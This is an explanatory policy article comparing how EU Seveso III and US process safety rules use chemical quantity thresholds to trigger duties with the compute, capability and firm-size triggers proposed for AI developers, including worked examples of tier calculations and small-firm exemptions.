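# Hazard-quantity thresholds in chemical safety law, firm-size triggers, and the triggers used for AI

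## What can set off a safety duty: hazard, quantity, capability or size

A hazard-quantity threshold is the amount of a dangerous material at which legal safety duties begin. Chemical safety law in the European Union and the United States is based on these thresholds. A site that holds enough chlorine has duties that a site with a few cylinders does not, and the threshold is the same for a family firm as for a multinational. Many other laws instead depend on the size of the company, measured by its staff, revenue or spending. Lawmakers who write rules for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have used both approaches. They count the computation used to build a model, and some also count the developer's revenue.

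### Where the chemical thresholds came from

On 1 June 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a chemical plant at Flixborough, in eastern England, and several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped hot and under pressure. The vapour exploded, killing 28 people on the site and damaging 1,821 houses, shops and factories, according to *Major Hazards*, a history by an official of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (Williams, 1992). A committee of experts that the Executive set up after the explosion proposed to define a major hazard by a list of named substances, each with a quantity above which an accident could do serious harm outside the site. On 10 July 1976 a runaway reaction at the ICMESA plant in Meda, north of Milan, spread a cloud containing dioxin over the neighbouring town of Seveso (Magenta, 2026). Far less escaped than at Flixborough, but *The Seveso II Directive*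 (Wettig and Porter, 1999) describes a release of kilograms of a substance that can kill in microgram doses, and says more than 600 people had to leave their homes. The EU's forerunner, the European Communities (1982), responded with the first Seveso Directive, whose preamble refers to substances that are "particularly dangerous in certain quantities".

In 1984 toxic methyl isocyanate leaked from the Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed more than 2,500 people, according to Wettig and Porter. The Europeans revised some of their threshold quantities in response. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 1986 that made set quantities of extremely hazardous substances the trigger for local emergency planning. In 1990 it ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, to write a safety standard for chemical processes. OSHA issued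 *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), whose preamble cites Bhopal alongside American disasters, including an October 1989 accident at a Phillips 66 plant that killed 24 people. The Environmental Protection Agency added a companion rule to protect people outside the plant later in the 1990s. Europe rewrote its directive twice. *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996) covered every establishment with sufficiently large quantities of dangerous substances. Its successor, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, covers more than 12,000 establishments, according to Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019).

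### Trigger, duty and depth

Arguments about whether to "regulate" someone tend to conflate the trigger, the duty and its depth. The trigger is the fact that brings a legal duty into force, so it determines whom the rule covers. The duty is what those people must do, and depth is how much of it is enough.

Seveso III imposes duties when dangerous substances are present at one location at or above set quantities. The operator must first notify the authority of the substances on site, the quantity and physical form of each, and what lies around the site. The operator must also write a policy for preventing major accidents. Only operators that reach the higher of two quantity thresholds must also produce a safety report, which has to demonstrate that they have identified the possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures against them. Article 8 requires the prevention policy to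 be "proportionate to the major-accident hazards", and the management system used to implement it to fit both those hazards and the complexity of the organisation or its activities.

The owner's size plays no part in the trigger, but that last phrase means something close to size can affect how much detail is required, so a small operator with one tank and a simple process may owe a much shorter file than a refinery. A complaint that a rule is too heavy for small firms may really be about the detail it requires, and a lawmaker can address that without exempting the small site. Article 5, by contrast, has no gradations. Every operator within the directive must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and must be able to prove it to the authority at any time. Wettig and Porter stress that the same article in the 1996 directive puts the burden of proof on the operator. They also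 point out that a company below the lower quantity threshold remains under ordinary health, safety and environmental law, so crossing the threshold adds to duties the company already has.

Heim and Koessler (2024) make a similar separation for AI in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They say a policymaker has to decide which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what to measure in those models, the value at which the risks begin, and what to require above that value. They also propose that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional requirements, such as a duty to report, and that burdensome, final requirements should depend on a measure that tracks the risk more closely.

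### Hazard, risk and proxies

Article 3 of the European Union's Seveso III Directive defines a hazard as "the intrinsic property of a dangerous substance or physical situation" with a potential to damage human health or the environment. It defines risk as "the likelihood of a specific effect occurring within a specified period" or in specified circumstances. Fifty tonnes of chlorine have the same intrinsic properties in a new tank with two shut-off valves as in a corroded tank beside a school, but the risk is very different.

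An inspector can establish the tonnage from a gauge and delivery notes, but estimating the likelihood of an accident takes an engineering study, which the operator is usually best placed to carry out. This seems to be why the directive uses quantity as its trigger and leaves most of the work on risk to the safety report. Wettig and Porter acknowledge that this approach assumes the risk of a major accident grows with the quantity on the site.

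Tonnage is therefore a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what lawmakers care about. The minimum driving age is a more familiar example. Legislators want drivers with judgement but cannot easily test for it, so they use age instead, which admits some reckless adults and excludes some careful teenagers. Any proxy can likewise cover too much, by catching cases that pose little danger, and too little, by missing cases that pose a great deal.

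Chemical law covers both too much and too little. A listed substance may come in a physical form that could never release enough matter or energy to cause a major accident, and Article 4 of Seveso III lets the European Commission propose removing such a substance from the directive's scope. The gaps in coverage were partly deliberate. Williams reports that the negotiators of the 1982 directive used quantity thresholds to limit its reach and avoid overstretching scarce resources. He notes that accidents with off-site consequences could therefore happen at sites the directive did not cover. A statutory threshold may thus reflect limited resources as well as a judgement about danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp boundaries. Wherever the threshold is set, a site just under it is hardly safer than one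 just over it.

### What lawmakers can measure, and the unit it belongs to

Quantity is one of at least five kinds of fact that can trigger a duty. The simplest is the nature of a thing. Under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, some duties fall on every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever the model's size, because small models can also cause problems such as copyright infringement. Lawmakers can also base a duty on how many people a thing reaches. Heim and Koessler cite the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks of their services. Each kind of trigger has its own unit, which is what must be measured to decide whether the duty applies.

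| What the trigger measures | Usual unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Anything of the kind | Being a general-purpose AI model |
| Quantity | Process, site or model | Tonnes of chlorine on a site; computation used in training |
| Capability | Model | Tested ability to carry out a cyberattack |
| Reach | Service | Monthly users of an online platform |
| Size of the owner | Firm | Staff, revenue or spending |

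The unit a threshold applies to can matter as much as the number. The first Seveso Directive applied to installations, meaning technical units within a plant, so an operator could escape its obligations by splitting activities and stores into smaller units. The 1996 directive applied instead to the establishment, the whole area under one operator's control. Wettig and Porter describe the change as the removal of a loophole. OSHA's standard applies to the process that uses the chemicals. For AI, the choice of unit is still in dispute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want statutes to cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. A duty on the whole firm avoids some arguments about where one model ends and the next begins, but a company's size is little guide to which of its activities is dangerous.

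### Counting computation and testing capability

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. Training uses arithmetic to adjust them as the model is exposed to a great deal of data. A single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations if it runs for a week.

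10<sup>20</sup> is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, so 10<sup>26</sup> is ten times 10<sup>25</sup>. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP until another order revoked it in January 2025, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records. Reaching the European figure would take some 53,000 A100s running at top speed for a week, or about a thousand running for a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation would cost roughly $7 million for the European figure and $70 million for the American one, assuming a rental price they call optimistic. They also report that the compute behind notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, a pace that multiplies it by ten about every twenty months.

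Sources disagree about which computation belongs in the total. A recital of the EU AI Act counts all the computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to particular tasks. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much computation in their data, and because developers fine-tune so often that constant re-measurement would be a burden. None of the compute regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model uses to answer its users.

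Training compute is only indirectly linked to harm. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts at a later point in the same chain. Testers give the model tasks that a person would have to complete to do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer system, and record how far it gets. Heim and Koessler add that testers should first apply fine-tuning and similar enhancements to bring out the model's full capabilities. Some large developers already tie their own precautions to such capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind,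 each of which defines capability levels that call for stronger security and tighter release controls.

Capability looks like the better trigger because it is closer to the harm, but it is hard to assess, especially in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that basing scrutiny on capabilities would be more direct, but notes that people often learn what a model can do only after it is trained or even released, whereas a developer can estimate compute beforehand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that evaluations fail to address unknown failure modes, and it is hard to see how a test could cover a danger nobody had imagined. The choice of test also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on benchmarks of general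 ability.

### The amount or the owner

The European Union's Seveso III mentions small and medium-sized enterprises once in its recitals, in a sentence about merging overlapping procedures to reduce administrative burdens, and proposes no exemption for them there. Much of the reason is physical, since the same release of chlorine under the same conditions makes the same cloud whether the company has ten employees or fifty thousand. The owner's size still matters to lawmakers, because revenue gives some idea of who can afford safety engineers and lawyers, and a regulator can find it in the company's accounts.

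Training compute resembles both a hazard quantity and a measure of firm size. Like tonnage, it is an amount of something, and it gives a rough sign of danger. But Heim and Koessler also count it as an advantage that compute tracks cost, because a well-placed threshold then spares start-ups and academic researchers. As long as only rich developers can train the most capable models, nobody has to say whether the danger or the developer's means justifies the duty. Heim and Koessler expect cheaper chips and better algorithms to bring less well-resourced developers over any fixed threshold. A legislature must then either hold small developers to the same duties, as chemical law does with small warehouses, or find a reason to exempt them.

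## How Seveso III counts dangerous substances and sorts sites into two tiers

A company calculates whether Seveso III, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), applies to one of its sites. The calculation uses a list of what the site holds, the official hazard classification of each item, and the table of quantities in Annex I of the directive. The result puts the site outside the directive, in the lower tier, or in the upper tier.

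The operator first has to determine the site's boundaries. Seveso III counts pipework, warehouses, private railway sidings and unloading quays as part of the establishment. It excludes some sites and activities regardless of the quantity of material involved, including military sites, mines, offshore oil and gas production, landfills, and transport by pipeline, road or rail between establishments.

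The transport exclusion extends to temporary storage directly connected with a journey, so a warehouse operator may argue that some of its stock does not count. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018), which records conclusions from discussions with European Commission staff, gives the example of a warehouse with 20 tonnes of highly toxic substances whose operator claims that 16 tonnes are only in transit. If the claim held, 4 tonnes would remain and the directive would not apply. The group rejects the claim because the warehouse's purpose is to store such goods, so all 20 tonnes count and the site falls in the upper tier. The group's answers show how officials read the directive, but they are not binding, since only the European Court of Justice can settle what the directive means.

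### Classifying a substance and finding its two quantities

The operator classifies each substance by the kind and severity of its hazard, under the EU's general regulation on the classification and labelling of chemicals. Part 1 of Annex I assigns quantities to those classes. Its entries start with H for dangers to health, P for physical dangers such as fire and explosion, E for dangers to aquatic life, and O for a few other dangers, all of them reactions such as giving off toxic gas in contact with water. H1, for example, is the most severe class of acute poison. Part 2 lists 48 named substances and groups of substances with their own quantities.

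| Substance or class | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flammable liquids (P5c) | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Petrol, diesel, kerosene and heavy fuel oil | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Most severe acute poisons (H1) | 5 | 20 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |
| Dioxins and related furans | none | 0.001 |

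The upper-tier quantities in this selection range from one kilogram to 50,000 tonnes. The ratio between the upper-tier and lower-tier quantities also varies, from ten for ordinary flammable liquids to two and a half for chlorine. Six entries have no lower-tier quantity, including those for the substances released at Bhopal and Seveso. According to the Seveso Expert Group, operators holding these substances have no duties under the entry until they reach the upper-tier quantity, at which point all the duties apply.

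Where a substance has its own entry in Part 2, that entry normally overrides the general class and can be stricter or looser. Chlorine belongs to the second class of acute poisons, for which the quantities are 50 and 200 tonnes, and its own entry is much stricter. The entry for petroleum products is looser. The expert group notes that these products typically count as flammable or as hazardous to aquatic life, and the relevant aquatic class has quantities of 200 and 500 tonnes, a small fraction of those in their own entry. The group explains that the technology for handling them is standardised and that the legislators wanted to keep small petrol stations out of the directive. This is probably the closest Annex I comes to sparing small businesses. But the relief depends on the product and the quantity, so a multinational's filling station benefits as much as an independent one, and a small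 company with a very large fuel depot gets no extra relief.

Temperature and pressure can also change which entry applies to a substance. Flammable liquids kept above their boiling point have a lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes and an upper-tier threshold of 50 tonnes, compared with 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes for the same liquids in an ordinary tank. The expert group gives the example of a site with 5,000 tonnes of o-xylene, a solvent, at ambient temperature, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes above boiling point. It tells operators to treat these as three different substances. The site reaches the lower tier on its ambient-temperature stock alone, but its upper-tier total is a quarter of the threshold. Counting every tonne under the strictest class would put the site at 100 times the upper-tier threshold.

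Seveso III treats a mixture like the pure substance only as long as it keeps the same hazard classification, so a weak enough solution of methanol no longer counts as methanol. To work out a site's tier, an inspector needs to know what each material is and how concentrated it is, as well as its weight. For flammable liquids, the inspector also needs to know how hot the operator keeps them.

### Which tonnes count

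The operator counts the largest quantity that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time, not the yearly average, because an accident could happen when the tanks are full. Member states estimate this maximum differently. The Seveso Expert Group mentions expected stocks, storage capacity and the amount in the site's permit as possible ways to estimate it. A large tank that its owner never fills may therefore count as a larger quantity in one member state than in another.

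Operators must also consider substances they never intended to have, because Article 3 defines the presence of dangerous substances to include those that a process could foreseeably generate if it went out of control. The Seveso accident explains this rule. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) recounts that the plant produced trichlorophenol, a herbicide ingredient. Counting only purchases and products would therefore have missed the dioxin formed in the accident.

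According to the expert group, the directive can apply even to a site that exceeds a threshold briefly, because it has no provision for excluding short periods. A depot that usually keeps 9 tonnes of chlorine and takes an extra tonne before a holiday is a lower-tier establishment while it holds the extra tonne. The group adds that a site whose stocks fall below the threshold for a while may prefer to keep complying, since it would otherwise have to submit its documents again. The group makes a practical exception for fuel in the tanks of aircraft parked at airports, partly because the aircraft stand there for only a limited time. Fuel in the airport's own storage and pipes still counts.

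The directive allows operators to ignore a stock of 2 percent or less of the relevant threshold if it is kept where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, 2 percent of the lower-tier quantity is 200 kilograms, or a few cylinders. A cylinder beside a large tank of flammable liquid might fail the location condition.

The expert group applies this allowance location by location. An operator with a large stock of a substance in one building can still leave out a small, isolated stock of the same substance in another. The allowance affects only the calculation of whether the directive applies. If the site then needs a safety report, the operator must still mention the small stocks in it and explain why they pose no major-accident hazard.

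### How several small stocks reach the threshold together

A site may hold many dangerous substances, each below its own threshold. The summation rule in Note 4 to Annex I deals with this by turning every stock into a fraction. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, *q*, by that substance's threshold, *Q*, and adds up the results:

*q*<sub>1</sub>/*Q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub>/*Q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub>/*Q*<sub>3</sub> + … ≥ 1

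A site is in the upper tier if the sum reaches 1 with the upper-tier thresholds, and in the lower tier if it reaches 1 only with the lower-tier thresholds. The operator calculates the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and only one of the three sums has to reach 1. A substance with several hazards counts towards each sum that covers one of them.

A site might hold 4 tonnes of chlorine, 20 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia and 1 tonne of an H1 poison that the directive doesn't list by name. All three are toxic, so they all count toward the health sum.

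| Stock | Share of lower-tier threshold | Share of upper-tier threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 t chlorine | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/25 = 0.16 |
| 20 t anhydrous ammonia | 20/50 = 0.40 | 20/200 = 0.10 |
| 1 t H1 substance | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| **Sum** | **1.00** | **0.31** |

The site is in the lower tier, although none of its stocks reaches even half of its own lower-tier quantity. Its sum is exactly 1. If the operator removed 100 kilograms of chlorine, the sum would fall to 0.99 and the directive would no longer apply, as long as the other two sums stayed below 1.

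The outcome depends on which threshold is used for chlorine. The Seveso Expert Group has clarified that a named substance keeps its own threshold in the sum. Someone could argue for the 50-tonne threshold of chlorine's general toxicity class instead, since the sum combines substances of a class. That would reduce chlorine's share from 0.40 to 0.08 and the total to 0.68. In another of the group's examples, a company has 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide, which both have a lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes. Neither substance reaches its threshold, but both are flammable, so their shares are added together and come to 1.6.

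The directive keeps the three sums separate because the harms differ in kind, so it does not add half a threshold of poison to half a threshold of explosives. Each sum is still crude, because it treats two tanks at opposite ends of a large site the same as two tanks side by side, even if no plausible accident could involve both. The sums also leave out section O substances, unless another classification brings them in, so an operator could hold just under the threshold for each of two such substances and remain outside the directive.

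The 2 percent allowance leaves another gap, at least on a literal reading. Suppose the operator in the worked example divided the tonne of H1 poison among ten isolated stores of 100 kilograms, each holding exactly 2 percent of the 5-tonne threshold. If none of them could start a major accident elsewhere on the site, the operator could ignore all ten, and the health sum would drop to 0.80. Dividing the poison might make the site safer, since no single leak could release the whole tonne, but it would also remove the operator's duty to tell the authority about 4 tonnes of chlorine and 20 tonnes of ammonia.

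### Thirty depots and a ten-person firm

Annex I applies its thresholds to each establishment, not to a firm's total holdings. A large distributor could keep 9 tonnes of chlorine at each of thirty depots in thirty towns, with no significant quantity of any other dangerous substance. It would own 270 tonnes, more than ten times the upper-tier quantity, but Seveso III would cover none of the depots because each holds only 0.9 of the 10-tonne lower-tier quantity. By contrast, a firm with ten employees that keeps 25 tonnes of chlorine at its only site is an upper-tier operator.

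The result makes sense as a rule about how bad an accident at one place could be, though it may look perverse to anyone who thinks of regulation as something for big companies. The distributor's 270 tonnes are spread across thirty towns, so no single failure can release them all. An accident at any one of its sites could release at most 9 tonnes, while an accident at the small firm's site could release 25.

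The rule ignores the combined risk from the distributor's thirty depots. Any of them could have a 9-tonne release, and the same management runs them all. If head office bought a badly designed valve for every depot, they would all have the same fault, and no Seveso authority would have received a document that could reveal it. A legislature that wanted to limit the total number of chlorine accidents would have reason to count the depots together, while one that mainly feared catastrophes would not.

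A site's tier depends heavily on where its boundary lies. If the distributor moved two depots onto one location under its control, it would have 18 tonnes there and enter the lower tier. A third depot would bring the total to 27 tonnes and put the site in the upper tier. Adding 5 tonnes of ammonia to an existing depot would also bring it into the lower tier, since 9/10 and 5/50 add up to 1. The threshold quantities also give companies an incentive to keep stocks apart, which may reduce the worst possible accident or may just place smaller hazards in more towns.

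### What each tier owes

Seveso III sets basic duties for lower-tier sites and considerably more numerous and detailed duties for upper-tier sites.

| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the authority | Yes | Yes |
| Write a prevention policy and review it at least every five years | Yes | Yes |
| Run a formal safety management system | Yes, or other suitable means | Yes |
| Write a safety report and review it at least every five years | No | Yes |
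| Internal and external emergency plans, with tests at least every three years | No | Yes |
| Information for the public | Permanently available | Also goes, unrequested, to everyone an accident could affect |
| Longest normal gap between inspections | Three years | One year |

A site that crosses a threshold because its operator changes the inventory counts as a new establishment, and the operator must submit the paperwork a reasonable time before the change. A site that comes under the directive for another reason, for instance because regulators reclassify a substance, has a year to submit its notification and prevention policy and two years to submit a safety report. Operators must also report significant changes in quantity in advance. The Seveso Expert Group has said that a 10 percent change would often be significant, and that a smaller change could be significant at a site with very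 large stocks.

The prevention policy sets out the operator's aims, the responsibilities of management and a commitment to keep improving the control of hazards. The safety report covers much more. It must set out accident scenarios, show that the plant's design, construction, operation and maintenance are adequately safe, and give planners the information they need to decide what others may build nearby. The authority must examine the report and communicate its conclusions before a new upper-tier site starts construction or operation, and it can prohibit the site from operating. In practice this is close to a licence, although the directive does not use that term.

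Operators and public authorities share emergency planning. The operator writes the internal plan in consultation with workers at the site. It also gives the authorities the information for an external plan, which they must complete within two years. The authorities can waive the external plan if they conclude from the safety report that it is unnecessary. Several countries do this when they judge that no accident would have effects beyond the site boundary, according to the European Commission's *Implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025).

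The Commission's figures suggest that authorities, too, have trouble keeping up with these duties. From 2019 to 2022 an average of 96 percent of upper-tier sites had an external plan or permission to do without one, but in 2022 the responsible bodies had not tested 21 percent of the existing plans in the previous three years. Authorities inspected 65 percent of upper-tier sites at least annually and 86 percent of lower-tier sites at least every three years. Inspecting an upper-tier site less than once a year does not necessarily breach the directive, which permits other intervals if the inspection programme is based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Several governments blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for missed inspections.

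An authority must shut down all or part of a site if the operator's precautions are seriously deficient, and may do so if the operator fails to submit the required documents. Nine member states reported that they ordered full or partial shutdowns for deficient precautions between 2019 and 2022, at 67 establishments, or 0.6 percent of the total.

### Where the organisation enters

Article 8(5) is the only place in the directive's main duties where anything like the operator's size matters. It requires the safety management system to suit the hazards and "the complexity of the organisation or the activities of the establishment".

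The phrase seems to refer to how people run the site, including its shifts, contractors and lines of responsibility, more than to the corporate group that owns it. The list of annexes in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) describes Annex III, which elaborates on Article 8(5), as dealing with "the organisation of the establishment". Complexity is also distinct from headcount. A small firm that runs a hazardous reaction in batches, with several contractors on site, may need a more elaborate system than a large firm with one storage tank that is left undisturbed.

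Lower-tier operators may also carry out their prevention policy by "other appropriate means, structures and management systems", proportionate to the hazards, as long as they take account of the principles in Annex III. For the distributor with a single 10-tonne depot, this might mean a written procedure and a named manager instead of a full formal system.

The ten-person firm with 25 tonnes of chlorine gets less relief. A simple organisation can have a simple management system, so the document describing it may be short. But the firm must still produce the safety report, the internal emergency plan and the information for its neighbours. Article 10 requires the report to contain at least the information listed in Annex II, with no reduced version for small operators. How much analysis the accident scenarios need depends on the chlorine rather than on the firm's organisation. Seveso III lets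 authorities accept equivalent information that an operator of any size has already prepared under other EU laws, which avoids some duplication.

### Neighbours, unclassified substances and harmless ones

Article 9 deals with domino effects, such as a fire spreading from one operator's site to another's. The authority identifies establishments, or groups of them, whose proximity and combined inventories could make a major accident more likely or more serious. Their operators must then exchange information so that each can take account of the overall hazard in its prevention policy, its management system and any safety report or emergency plan it has. They must also cooperate in informing the public and neighbouring sites outside the directive's scope.

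However, the directive does not add together the quantities held at neighbouring sites run by different operators. Article 9 leaves each site in the tier that its own stock determines, so a lower-tier plant does not move up because it stands beside a refinery. The article also does not bring new sites under the directive. If two unrelated companies had adjacent depots with 9 tonnes of chlorine each, both would remain outside the directive, while one company holding the same 18 tonnes there would be in the lower tier. Ownership does affect the result in that one respect. A covered site nearby would still have to mention the two depots in its notification as possible sources of danger, if it had the details.

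Annex I also covers unclassified materials. The main example is waste, which the general regulation on chemicals does not cover and whose composition can vary from load to load. Under Note 5, if such a material has properties that give it a major-accident potential equivalent to that of a listed substance under the conditions at the site, it provisionally takes the most similar entry and that entry's quantities. The Seveso Expert Group says that the operator must classify the material and may use the waste's origin, practical experience, tests or its transport classification. The group applies the same approach to contaminated soil once somebody stores or processes it, but soil still in the ground does not count.

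Article 4 provides a way to exclude listed substances that cannot cause a major accident. The Commission has to assess whether such an accident is "impossible in practice", both in normal operation and in abnormal conditions that could reasonably be foreseen. It considers the substance's physical form, properties that govern how far it would spread, such as vapour pressure, its maximum concentration in mixtures and, where appropriate, its packaging. A member state can start the process by submitting a justification with supporting data. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission may propose an exclusion, which takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council legislate for it.

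Bringing an unclassified material into the count is therefore much easier than taking a listed one out. The operator and the local authority can apply Note 5 straight away at one site, while Article 4 requires a change in EU law, which then applies to everyone. An operator who believes that its own stock is harmless cannot get an individual exemption from the count. Article 25 lets the Commission adapt Annexes II to VI to technical progress by itself, under the scrutiny of Parliament and the Council, but this power does not extend to the substances and quantities in Annex I. This gives industry stable numbers but makes errors in them slow to correct.

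### How many sites are in each tier, and whether the law is changing

The latest official breakdown is for 2022, when the directive covered 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states. The European Commission reports that, on average over 2019 to 2022, 43 percent of sites were in the upper tier and 57 percent in the lower. It does not give a number for each tier, but applying those shares to the 2022 total gives roughly 4,800 upper-tier and 6,300 lower-tier sites. Germany had 34 percent of the total, followed by France with 11 percent and Italy with 9 percent.

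The number is growing slowly. The Commission counted 10,836 sites in the same countries in 2018, 223 fewer than in the later count, although its text gives the increase as 168. Older totals are higher mainly because they include the United Kingdom, which had about 8 percent of the sites when it was a member. According to Magenta, the Commission still put the number at about 11,000 in July 2026, for the fiftieth anniversary of the Seveso accident. The next national reports will cover 2023 to 2026 and are due in 2027. According to the European Environment Agency's *About the Industrial Safety site*, the agency took over the databases of sites and accidents in January 2026 and has asked countries to verify the transferred data.

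Many of these sites are not chemical factories. Power generation, supply and distribution accounts for 15 percent, fuel storage for 11 percent, and wholesale and retail for 9 percent. The European Commission's short summary, *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), also mentions agriculture and the manufacture of food and drink. A trigger based on quantity applies wherever businesses keep enough chlorine or fuel, including in industries where people do not think of their work as hazardous.

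Some evidence suggests that the two tiers separate more dangerous sites from less dangerous ones. Member states published reports of 87 accidents and near misses for 2019 to 2022, 62 of which counted as major accidents. Most of the 87 happened at upper-tier sites, even though these are the minority. But the comparison is partly circular, because one of the criteria for reporting a major accident is that it involves at least 5 percent of a substance's upper-tier quantity, which sites with large stocks can meet more easily. The European Commission also takes the low number of major accidents, which it puts at fewer than 22 a year, as evidence that the directive helps to prevent them. Without figures for similar sites just below the thresholds, it is difficult to tell how much of the low number is due to the directive and how much to better engineering or ordinary safety law.

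The Commission does not appear to have proposed any revision of Seveso III in 2025 or 2026, and the legislators have not adopted one. In its September 2025 report, the Commission identified climate-related disasters, hydrogen and battery storage as growing concerns, but it made no legislative proposal and responded mainly with better enforcement and exchanges of expertise. In January 2025, it simplified the form governments use to report to it, but did not change operators' duties.

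A separate effort to reduce administrative burdens in environmental law does not seem to affect Seveso III. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) covers a draft law that would amend four directives, including those on waste and industrial emissions, but the draft law's title does not include Seveso III. *Seveso disaster*, a report by the Italian news agency AgenSIR, says the Commission promised at the anniversary to keep the Seveso framework "fit for purpose". That may point to a later revision, but for now operators work with the quantities that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2012.

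## The US process safety rule and its refusal to exempt small firms

Process safety management (PSM), the main American rule for protecting workers from chemical disasters, is simpler than Seveso III. It sets one threshold for each chemical instead of two, and applies it to a process rather than a whole site. Once a process reaches the threshold, the employer must carry out the entire programme, regardless of its headcount or revenue. OSHA considered exempting small businesses when it wrote the rule, but decided against it and published its reasons.

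### Which processes the rule covers

The rule covers a process in two main cases, according to the current text of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations. The process may involve a chemical listed in Appendix A at or above the quantity given there, or it may involve at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of an easily ignited gas or a liquid with a flashpoint below 100 °F (37.8 °C), on site in one location. The flashpoint is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to catch fire. Petrol and many common solvents have flashpoints below this limit.

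The threshold quantities are low by European standards. OSHA first proposed 5,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia and then set the threshold at 10,000, while Seveso III's lower tier starts at 50 tonnes, about eleven times as much. For chlorine, the PSM threshold is 1,500 pounds, or 680 kilograms. A depot with 9 tonnes of chlorine in one tank falls just below the Seveso III threshold but holds about thirteen times the PSM quantity.

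Whether a plant reaches the threshold depends partly on what counts as one process. The definition in the eCFR includes any use, storage, manufacture, handling or on-site movement of a highly hazardous chemical. It treats vessels as a single process if they are joined by pipes, or if they are separate but stand where the chemical "could be involved in a potential release". If a plant keeps 1,400 pounds of chlorine in each of two distant buildings, neither store reaches the 1,500-pound threshold, so the rule does not apply. If the owner connects the stores with a pipe, or moves them close enough that one accident could involve both, they become a single covered process with 2,800 pounds. Deciding whether two unconnected tanks are close enough to count as one process takes engineering judgement.

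OSHA settled on this unit during the rulemaking. Its 1990 proposal referred to "processes" in the plural, and companies asked whether they had to add up all the chlorine in a plant, or all the chlorine they used in a year. A few participants wanted plant-wide totals. Most replied that small amounts spread over several processes pose less danger of a catastrophe than the same total in one place, and OSHA agreed. It changed the wording to "a process" and explained that the quantity must be present at one point in time. The rule also doesn't add different chemicals together, as Seveso III's summation rule does, so a process with nine-tenths of the threshold amounts of both chlorine and ammonia is not covered.

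### Fuel, tank farms, shops and fireworks

Several exclusions exempt workplaces that hold large amounts of dangerous material. The rule does not count hydrocarbon fuels that a workplace burns only for its own needs, such as propane for heating or petrol for its vehicles, unless the fuel is part of a process containing another covered chemical. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, understood this as excluding "the enormous number of small business locations" that the rule would otherwise cover only because of their heating fuel. It agreed with OSHA that the rule should still count fuel for furnaces and heaters in a covered process. The fuel exclusion helps many small firms, as Seveso III's petroleum entry does, but employers of any size can use it.

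Another exclusion covers low-flashpoint liquids in atmospheric tanks, which operate at or slightly above normal air pressure, as long as the liquid stays below its boiling point without refrigeration. A depot that stores 30,000 tonnes of petrol this way would be an upper-tier establishment in Europe, but this kind of storage does not trigger PSM, whatever the quantity. OSHA excluded these tanks because it did not think they had the same potential for catastrophe and because its older standard on flammable liquids already regulated them.

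The rule also leaves out retail facilities, oil and gas well drilling and servicing, and remote facilities that employees visit only periodically. A facility counts as remote only if it is far from all other buildings, processes and people. That condition makes sense in a rule that protects workers, because a release causes no injuries when no one is nearby. The retail exclusion has been more contentious, especially after the 2013 explosion at a fertiliser business in West, Texas.

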